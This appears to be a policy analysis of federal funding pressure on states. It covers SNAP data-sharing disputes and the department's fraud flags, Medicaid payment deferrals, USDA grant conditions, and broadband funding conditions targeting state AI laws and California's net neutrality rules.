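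2. Software compares the rows with one another and with other records, including Social Security data, the federal immigration-status system known as SAVE, and a list of people disqualified from SNAP.
3. It flags a row that fails a check. Other checks look for odd patterns, such as heavy use of a benefit card in another state.
4. The department has returned flags to some states and asked them to review a sample from each category and report what they found.

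A flag shows that two records conflict but not which one is wrong. If a clerk mistypes one digit of a woman's Social Security number, her record may match that of a man who died years ago. In a state with a million recipients, one such error per thousand people would put 1,000 wrong numbers in the file, and each could match a stranger's record or none. The table gives the department's counts for the 29 agencies, with an innocent explanation for each kind of flag.

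| Flag | Records | Median agency | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder Social Security number | 441,572 | 2,462 | A newborn's real number has not arrived yet |
| Same number twice in one state | 247,575 | 467 | The state added a row when the person moved |
| Dead, by Social Security records | 185,986 | 2,005 | A clerk mistyped the number |
| Same number in two states | 108,670 | 2,057 | The person moved between the dates of two files |
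| No Social Security number | 26,333 | 254 | The state's file left the field blank |
| Disqualified but active | 4,442 | 56 | The disqualification has ended |

Judging by the medians, many of the flags seem to result from how states keep records. The median of the 29 agencies had 467 flags for numbers that appear twice in one state. The 15 agencies at or below the median therefore had at most 7,005 of the 247,575 flags, and the other 14 had at least 97 percent. By the same calculation, 14 agencies had more than 91 percent of the placeholder numbers. Large-scale fraud in a few states could produce this pattern, but so could a few states that create several rows for one person or give placeholder numbers to household members who receive no benefits. The department acknowledged that some states had sent several rows for the same recipient, and said it had taken care to use the current one.

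The department described the results as at least $3 billion a year in "potential fraud, waste, and abuse". It estimated the amount in each category by multiplying the number of flags by $2,256, a year of average benefits. This method assumes that every flag was correct and that all the flagged benefits were improper for a full year. Even so, the six categories total $2.29 billion, and the table does not account for the remaining $700 million.

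The May report does not give the share of flags that states confirmed after reviewing the cases, which is the figure needed to judge how reliable the flags are. The department had asked for that information and promised to use it to improve the checks. Michigan's unemployment agency also treated computer matches as evidence of fraud, and reviewers later reversed most of the resulting accusations. The SNAP process is safer because the department sends its flags to state staff, who can investigate before anyone loses benefits. But a state facing a large bill for payment errors has reason to act quickly on a federal list.

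Little is public about any use of AI on the records. In a privacy assessment from June 2025, the department described the checks as "automated scripts and queries" with matching algorithms designed to limit false matches. Asked on the form whether the system searches for predictive patterns or anomalies, the department gave a general account of its purposes and did not say yes or no. In December 2025, the states asked how the department would use AI and what its AI policy was. A spokesperson would not comment on the litigation.

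### Who may see the records

The federal government pays almost the full cost of SNAP benefits, nearly $100 billion a year, and argues that it may therefore check who receives them. The SNAP law also requires states to open their records to federal inspection, and Congress strengthened that requirement after states had hidden errors from quality control reviewers. The government can also argue that one state cannot easily tell whether a recipient is also enrolled in another.

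The states answer that federal officials already have ways to do all of this. The National Accuracy Clearinghouse finds people enrolled in two states, a separate system lists people disqualified for fraud, and quality control estimates wrong payments. Rules for those systems limit who can see the data and what they can do with it. The states proposed a similar arrangement. They would first send redacted or combined data and then provide individual cases on request, and the federal government would delete the details soon afterward.

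Immigration enforcement is the states' main privacy concern. The department wrote that it did not use the data for that purpose, and people in the country illegally cannot receive SNAP. But many eligible children live with parents who are not eligible, and the files include the whole household. The department checks immigration status through SAVE, which the Department of Homeland Security runs. The states consider sharing the records with Homeland Security illegal, and they wanted a firm promise that the agency and its immigration agents would not use them.

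In its privacy assessment, the department wrote in one passage that it would collect data from 2020 onward and in another that it would collect data from 2000 onward. It left notice and consent to the states, so a person who applied in 2021 would have had no warning of the federal database unless her state had provided it. The department also described encryption, strict security standards and limits on staff access.

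The government's strongest argument supports inspecting individual cases, and quality control already gives federal reviewers complete files for sampled households. A permanent copy of every household's file is harder to justify if the states' offer would find the same duplicates. Federal oversight of AI would also require complete records, because an auditor would need them to test a state's software. States that have spent two years in court over this demand will probably resist the next one, even if its purpose is to protect applicants.

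### Medicaid money held back

In Medicaid, CMS has gone beyond threats and used two powers against Minnesota, according to Manatt's *Medicaid Program Integrity Update*. The first is deferral. After a state pays a clinic and claims the federal share, CMS holds back that share while it asks for evidence that the claim was proper. If the evidence falls short, the deferral can become a disallowance. The second is withholding future payments, though the state can demand a hearing first.

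Suppose a state with a 50 percent match spends $200 million on home care and claims $100 million. If CMS defers the claim, the care has already been delivered and paid for, so the state must cover the missing $100 million until the dispute ends. CMS withholds the money before it examines the evidence, an approach critics described as "attack first, ask questions later". This makes deferral much easier to use than a formal cut-off, which a state can delay at many steps.

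| Date in 2026 | What CMS did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before late February | Threatened to withhold future money from Minnesota | The state asked for a hearing, which CMS had not scheduled by early March |
| February 25 | Deferred about $260 million for Minnesota | The state sued on March 3 |
| By late May | Had held back more than $1 billion from California | CMS paused more money in July |
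| July 21 | Paused another $1 billion for California and Minnesota | KFF had asked in June which states might be next |

The May figure comes from Healthcare Dive and the July figure from Pifer Parduhn's *Trump administration pauses $1B in Medicaid payments to California, Minnesota* (2026). KFF's *What to Know About Recent Federal Actions Involving State Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026) raised the question of which states would become targets. CMS had already sent New York a warning letter in March, arguing that spending so far above national norms called for scrutiny.

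By July the deferrals had affected only states led by Democrats, which is the best evidence for the states' complaint of selective pressure. The SNAP lawsuits are weaker evidence because nearly all the states that refused had Democratic governors, so the government had few others to sue. The administration could reply that it acted where it found suspicious payments, and that in April it announced that all 50 states would have to explain how they recheck the providers they pay. CMS could test the complaint by publishing the criteria it uses to screen states and every state's result. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether a Republican-led state with similar billing would have been treated the same way.

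The department's inspector general used a more specific test on the units that prosecute Medicaid fraud, which states run mostly with federal money. In May 2026 HHS OIG (2026) wrote to Arizona's attorney general that every unit would have to meet all its federal obligations to keep its funding. It then stopped paying Hawaii's unit, which had received about $12 million in federal money between 2022 and 2025 without obtaining a fraud indictment or conviction, according to HHS OIG's *Hawaii Denial of Recertification Letter*.

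Extra checks also delay payments to people not suspected of wrongdoing. A new grant review that HHS began in January 2025 made grantees wait longer for their money, according to GAO's *Grants Management*, released on December 3, 2026. That review covers grants in general and is separate from the Medicaid deferrals.

CMS justified the deferrals by citing suspicious payments and possible fraud, much of it involving providers. None of the deferred money depended on how a state's software treated applicants. Still, the deferrals weaken the old assumption that Washington will never stop paying, and they give states another reason to choose strict fraud-detection software.

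### Conditions that Congress did not write

The Agriculture Department also attached new terms to its funding. On December 31, 2025, it published general conditions for every department grant and cooperative agreement, covering nutrition assistance along with research, forestry and youth programs. Four of them led to a lawsuit, as National Law Review's *States Challenge USDA’s Anti-DEI Funding Conditions* (2026) describes. Recipients must:

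- certify that they comply with federal antidiscrimination laws and "policies", including particular executive orders;
- spend no money to promote "gender ideology";
- fund nothing that permits male competitors in women's sports;
- fund nothing that lets people in the country illegally obtain taxpayer-funded benefits.

The department called the terms material "conditions of payment" and warned that recipients who broke them could face liability under the False Claims Act, the law the Justice Department had used against states that manipulated SNAP error rates. The government can win such a case only if the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. A state that signs the certification and misjudges an undefined "policy" could therefore face a fraud claim.

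Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on March 23, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. They argue that the terms are too vague to give the clear notice that *Pennhurst* requires and lack the connection to the programs' purpose that *Dole* requires. They also argue that the department had no power to add the terms, because Congress decided who qualifies for SNAP and the federal government must pay any state that runs the program by Congress's rules. They say the fourth condition contradicts a statute that makes children eligible for school lunches regardless of immigration status. The department added the terms without public comment, whereas the General Services Administration, which manages the federal registration system for grantees, proposed a similar certification in February and invited comments.

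The government argues that a funder may refuse to pay for discrimination or for benefits the law forbids. That argument is persuasive where a statute already bans the conduct, but the new terms would be unnecessary if they only required states to obey existing law.

On November 16, 2026, Judge Myong Joun refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Higham's *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules*. He did not decide whether the conditions are lawful. In other cases, federal judges in 2025 blocked conditions on transportation and homeland security grants that required states to help with immigration enforcement, and the administration later dropped both appeals.

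Federal officials have more discretion over many transportation and security grants than over SNAP, and so a better claim to set terms, yet they lost the cases over those grants. That may help the states suing in Massachusetts. The same reasoning would limit a future administration that wanted to protect applicants by adding a requirement to the department's general terms, such as testing AI tools for wrongful denials.

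## Grant conditions aimed at state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

The conditions on benefit programs govern how a state runs something the federal government pays for. In 2025 the Senate considered a different kind of condition, under which a state could lose broadband money for having its own AI laws, and President Trump later ordered one. Some of those laws cover software that can decide who gets a service. Colorado's, for example, required companies that build or use certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination.

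### The Senate vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress had created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In the final Senate drafts, the condition applied only to states that accepted part of an extra $500 million, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*.

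If Congress had divided the extra money in the same proportions as the original, a state with a $1 billion allocation would have gained about $12 million by accepting. It would also have put its broadband funding at risk if it then regulated AI. A state that declined would have kept its allocation and its AI laws.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. If Congress had enacted it, the condition would have been part of a statute, and states would have had little basis to argue that Congress had not authorized it. The vote could count against a later attempt to impose the same condition without Congress. When the Supreme Court limited federal power over power plant emissions in 2022, it noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. One failed provision is weaker evidence than repeated refusals, because senators had different reasons for opposing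 it.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one directs federal officials to challenge them in court and to make them expensive to keep. Three of its instructions involve money:

- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, or by March 11, 2026. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, the focus is on laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment. The order names only Colorado's law.
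- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, must bar states with listed laws from the program's "non-deployment funds", as far as federal law allows.
- Every agency must review its discretionary grants, in consultation with the White House adviser on AI. An agency could require a state not to pass such laws, or not to enforce existing ones while it receives the money, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

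The non-deployment money exists because NTIA rewrote BEAD's rules in June 2025. It voided three states' approved final plans, dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable, and opened the bidding to satellite and fixed wireless companies. It also withdrew approval for non-network spending, such as digital literacy programs. Cheaper plans left more than $21 billion unspent, about half of the program.

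The grant review could affect much more money, but how much is hard to predict. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year and that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. Medicaid is not discretionary, but one-off grants for benefit technology, like those the Labor Department canceled in 2025, could be. Bullock expects most discretionary grants to be unaffected because Congress did not design them to discourage AI laws, though some statutes may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason.

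The order also directs White House officials to draft a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill must not override laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, which would include rules for its Medicaid or SNAP office. That exemption covers only the proposed bill, so in principle the Commerce Department could still put a state law that requires a benefit agency to test AI tools on its list.

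### Whether the condition is constitutional

The Supreme Court's test for funding conditions comes from *South Dakota v. Dole*, the 1987 drinking-age case. McGrail applied the test to the broadband order and concluded that the administration would probably satisfy most of it.

The general welfare requirement is the easiest to meet, because courts defer to the government's view that promoting AI serves the public. The rule against inducing states to act unconstitutionally is also unlikely to matter, though that depends on what NTIA requires in its notice.

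The published figures favor the administration on coercion. West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, has an estimated share of the non-deployment money of roughly $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. That is more than five times the share South Dakota risked in *Dole* and less than a third of the share that the Court found coercive in the 2012 Medicaid case. The broadband money is also paid only once, unlike the annual Medicaid funding. Spread over four years, West Virginia's loss would be about 0.7 percent of its budget each year. Bullock thinks states have a plausible coercion claim but gives no figures for it, and McGrail's figures make it look weak.

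The condition must also relate to the program's purpose, and the administration has a real argument that it does. A subsidized network is useful only if people subscribe to it, and AI applications give them a reason to subscribe because the applications need fast connections. On this argument, if each state regulates AI differently, companies will offer fewer applications, demand will fall, and the public will get less from the networks it paid for. The argument also fits the non-deployment funds, since states had planned to spend some of them on getting people online.

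Even so, the connection is much looser than it was in *Dole*, where the condition concerned road safety and the money paid for roads. Here a state law would have to keep an AI company away, its absence would have to reduce demand for broadband, and the drop would have to be large enough to hurt a network. Bullock finds it hard to imagine how a transparency rule for AI developers could affect anyone's ability to lay cable. McGrail objects that the reasoning has no limit, because NTIA could use it to punish states for strict cryptocurrency laws, which also affect what people do online.

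The remaining requirement is clear notice. NTIA could give states notice in the ordinary sense by publishing the condition before they accept the money. But the condition must also have a basis in the statute, so whether the notice is constitutionally sufficient depends on what the broadband law allows.

### What the broadband law allows

The BEAD statute separates how much money a state gets from how the state may spend it. Congress set each state's allocation by a formula based on how many locations lack service. NTIA then reviews the state's spending plan and can approve it only if the proposed use is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the law and fits one of six categories. If a state fails to use its money, NTIA must redistribute it to the other states by the same formula.

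The order relies on the review power. McGrail argues that the words "public interest" describe the proposed spending and do not let NTIA judge the state's other laws. NTIA can reject a plan because it costs too much or leaves out homes that need service. If it could also reject every plan from a state whose AI laws it disliked, it could override the formula whenever it wanted, and the redistribution rule would have little effect.

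The administration could cite the last of the six categories, which covers any use NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals. But that category concerns what a state may buy, and the other five concern connections, maps, equipment and getting people online.

If a court found the text ambiguous, the states could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims power over matters of great economic and political significance. Two similar rules protect states when a federal agency attaches conditions to money or displaces their traditional powers. McGrail concedes that courts have applied the major questions doctrine mostly to regulations rather than grants. The states may not need that doctrine, though, because the *Pennhurst* rule, which requires conditions to be clear, was written for grants.

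### Why a state might still lose

A state with the better argument could still have trouble getting a court to hear it. The broadband law exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. Every challenge must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, so an honest mistake about the law is not grounds for overturning it.

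That would probably prevent states challenging NTIA from arguing that it acted arbitrarily, an argument that has worked for other states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the immigration conditions on transportation grants because the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Spending Clause.

The states could reply that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not made "under" the broadband law, so the limits on review do not apply. Courts rarely accept that argument, and the Supreme Court recently rejected it in a case where another route to review existed. Courts are more reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims, so the Spending Clause could become the states' main route into court, even though McGrail expects it to add little to the statutory argument.

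Bullock writes that the prospect of losing broadband money, perhaps for years, could discourage some states even if they would eventually win in court. He expects this to work mainly on smaller, conservative states with large rural populations, which need the money more and have less political reason to fight the administration. The effect would be hard to see, because a legislature that drops a bill rarely records that a federal grant was the reason.

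### What happened by late 2026

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department completed its list of onerous state AI laws. The notice needed to penalize states for laws on such a list had still not appeared in autumn 2026, months after NTIA first promised guidance.

In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on the unspent money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). What came on September 3 was a notice about building more networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) describes how it works:

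1. NTIA sends each state a list of places that still lack service but were not eligible for bidding the year before. Some companies had defaulted on other broadband programs or misreported their coverage.
2. The state reviews the list, publishes it and settles challenges from companies and local governments, which can take up to 97 days.
3. NTIA caps the state's spending at the number of approved locations multiplied by the average cost per location in its existing plan.
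4. The state has 90 days to take bids, and NTIA has another 90 to approve the winners.

The whole process could last about nine months and will probably use a small part of the $21 billion. In California, for instance, the average cost in the approved plan is about $5,250, so 10,000 new locations would mean a cap of about $52 million.

NTIA left all other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", in which it will also have to name the states that cannot receive the money because of their AI laws. The day after the notice, NTIA said that guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting for it on September 30 (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

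The delay has therefore affected states with no AI laws as much as states with many. This is a political problem for the administration because some of the pressure to release the money has come from its own party. Three Republican senators, from Nebraska, Kansas and Maine, wrote in March asking for the extra building round, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). After they got it, Deb Fischer of Nebraska said she wanted the rest of the money to be available for uses such as precision farming. NTIA said that most states were still finishing grant agreements and that it wanted everyone to concentrate on those. It has not said that the AI condition is holding up its guidance.

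There is also no clear example of another agency attaching a condition about state AI laws to a discretionary grant. This is limited evidence that agencies disregard those laws when awarding grants, because an agency that chooses among applicants can count a state's AI laws against its application without putting that in writing.

### Whether states changed their laws

Colorado, the one state the order singled out, repealed its AI law in 2026. The federal threat may have strengthened the case for repeal, but Colorado would probably have changed the law without it. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the law, had criticized it and had supported a federal ban on state AI laws partly to get rid of it. In August 2025, more than three months before the order, legislators had already postponed the law's start to June 2026. The law imposed long documentation requirements on businesses,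 and even Bullock, who doubts much of the order's legal reasoning, calls it "a pretty bad law".

In New York, by contrast, the governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, later in the same month as the order. California kept its own law for such developers. A leaked draft of the order had criticized the California law by name, but the published version omitted the criticism, and Bullock lowered his estimate of the chance that the law would be targeted from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

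Two large states kept their laws and one state repealed an unpopular law, which is poor evidence that the threat works. These are also the wrong states for judging it if Bullock is right that the pressure falls mainly on small ones. A better test would compare the number of AI bills introduced and passed in states with a lot of money at stake, such as West Virginia, with the number in similar states that have little at stake.

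### California and net neutrality

Another condition in the same program came closest to a real test. On November 18, 2025, NTIA updated the general terms for BEAD grants. Condition 50 requires a state to stop enforcing certain broadband rules against any participating company and its affiliates. These include price limits and net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally. The ban on enforcement applies statewide, including in places the grant does not fund, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

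California, which has the strongest net neutrality law in the country, had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion grant that would make its internet rules unenforceable for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The grant would serve 270,571 locations, just over half of them with fiber (Fierce Network, 2026).

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the condition, estimated that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, or about $11 for every dollar of the grant. Even if the true cost were a fifth of this upper estimate, the grant would be a bad bargain.

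California took the money anyway, the last state to do so. The governor's office presented the decision as a way to close the digital divide, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. In a letter dated November 2, the state's utilities commission accepted the award but rejected the condition, calling its terms vague and arguing that they did not override state law. The commission added that it could not waive its duties under state law or speak for other California officials who enforce the same rules. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its rule that certain phone companies must serve anyone who asks.

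*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported two days later that the administration was not giving those concerns much weight. The administration has little need to argue, because NTIA also controls the contracts. Each state must copy the required language into its agreements with the companies that will build the networks. If a state omits or changes the language, both the company's grant and the state's whole award are at risk, and NTIA has told companies to report the state to their federal program officer, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*. California has kept its legal arguments, and its commission wrote that it would sign the agreements if and when the disagreements are resolved. Until then, the networks have no signed contracts.

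The threat of losing federal money changed California policy before NTIA put the condition in writing. In 2025 a legislator dropped a bill requiring low-cost broadband plans, saying it put $1.86 billion in federal money at risk, according to Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California*. The state did defend a law it had already passed. If the AI condition works the same way, it will mostly stop new laws, and states with existing laws will accept the money and defend those laws.

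If California sues over Condition 50 and wins, the AI condition will be much harder to defend, because price and net neutrality rules at least apply to the companies and the service that the grant pays for. If California loses, a court could still reject the AI condition on the ground that AI, unlike broadband rules, is too remote from a broadband grant.

### How a broadband grant differs from a benefit program

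Withholding broadband money is a much smaller threat than cutting benefits. California's original allocation was $1.86 billion and its approved plan uses $1.42 billion, so an AI condition on the remainder would put at most about $440 million at risk. The state budgets more than $300 billion a year, and federal SNAP benefits alone total nearly $100 billion a year nationwide. A threat to withhold the broadband money therefore raises few coercion problems, but California can also afford to ignore it.

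The two kinds of funding also last for different lengths of time. A state spends a broadband grant once but gives up its rules for 14 years under Condition 50. Once the networks are built, NTIA can only threaten to take money back. SNAP and Medicaid pay every year, so a federal agency can start with a modest condition on AI and tighten it after seeing the results. A state that finds such a condition unworkable can press for changes without being bound for a decade.

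A condition on benefit software would be much more closely connected to its program than the broadband condition is. If USDA required states to test the AI that reads SNAP applications, it would be protecting the accuracy of payments that the federal government funds. The SNAP and Medicaid statutes don't mention AI either, but they cover accurate decisions and proper administration and let agencies write rules on those subjects. The broadband law has no comparable provisions that would apply to AI. States could also challenge a careless benefit rule as arbitrary, while the broadband law probably prevents them from challenging NTIA's decisions that way.

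The broadband conditions are easier to enforce. A federal lawyer can find out whether a state has an AI law by reading its statutes, and the companies that profit from Condition 50 will report a state that breaks it. A state's statutes don't show whether its software wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. Rejected applicants are not parties to the grant, and many do not know that software was involved.
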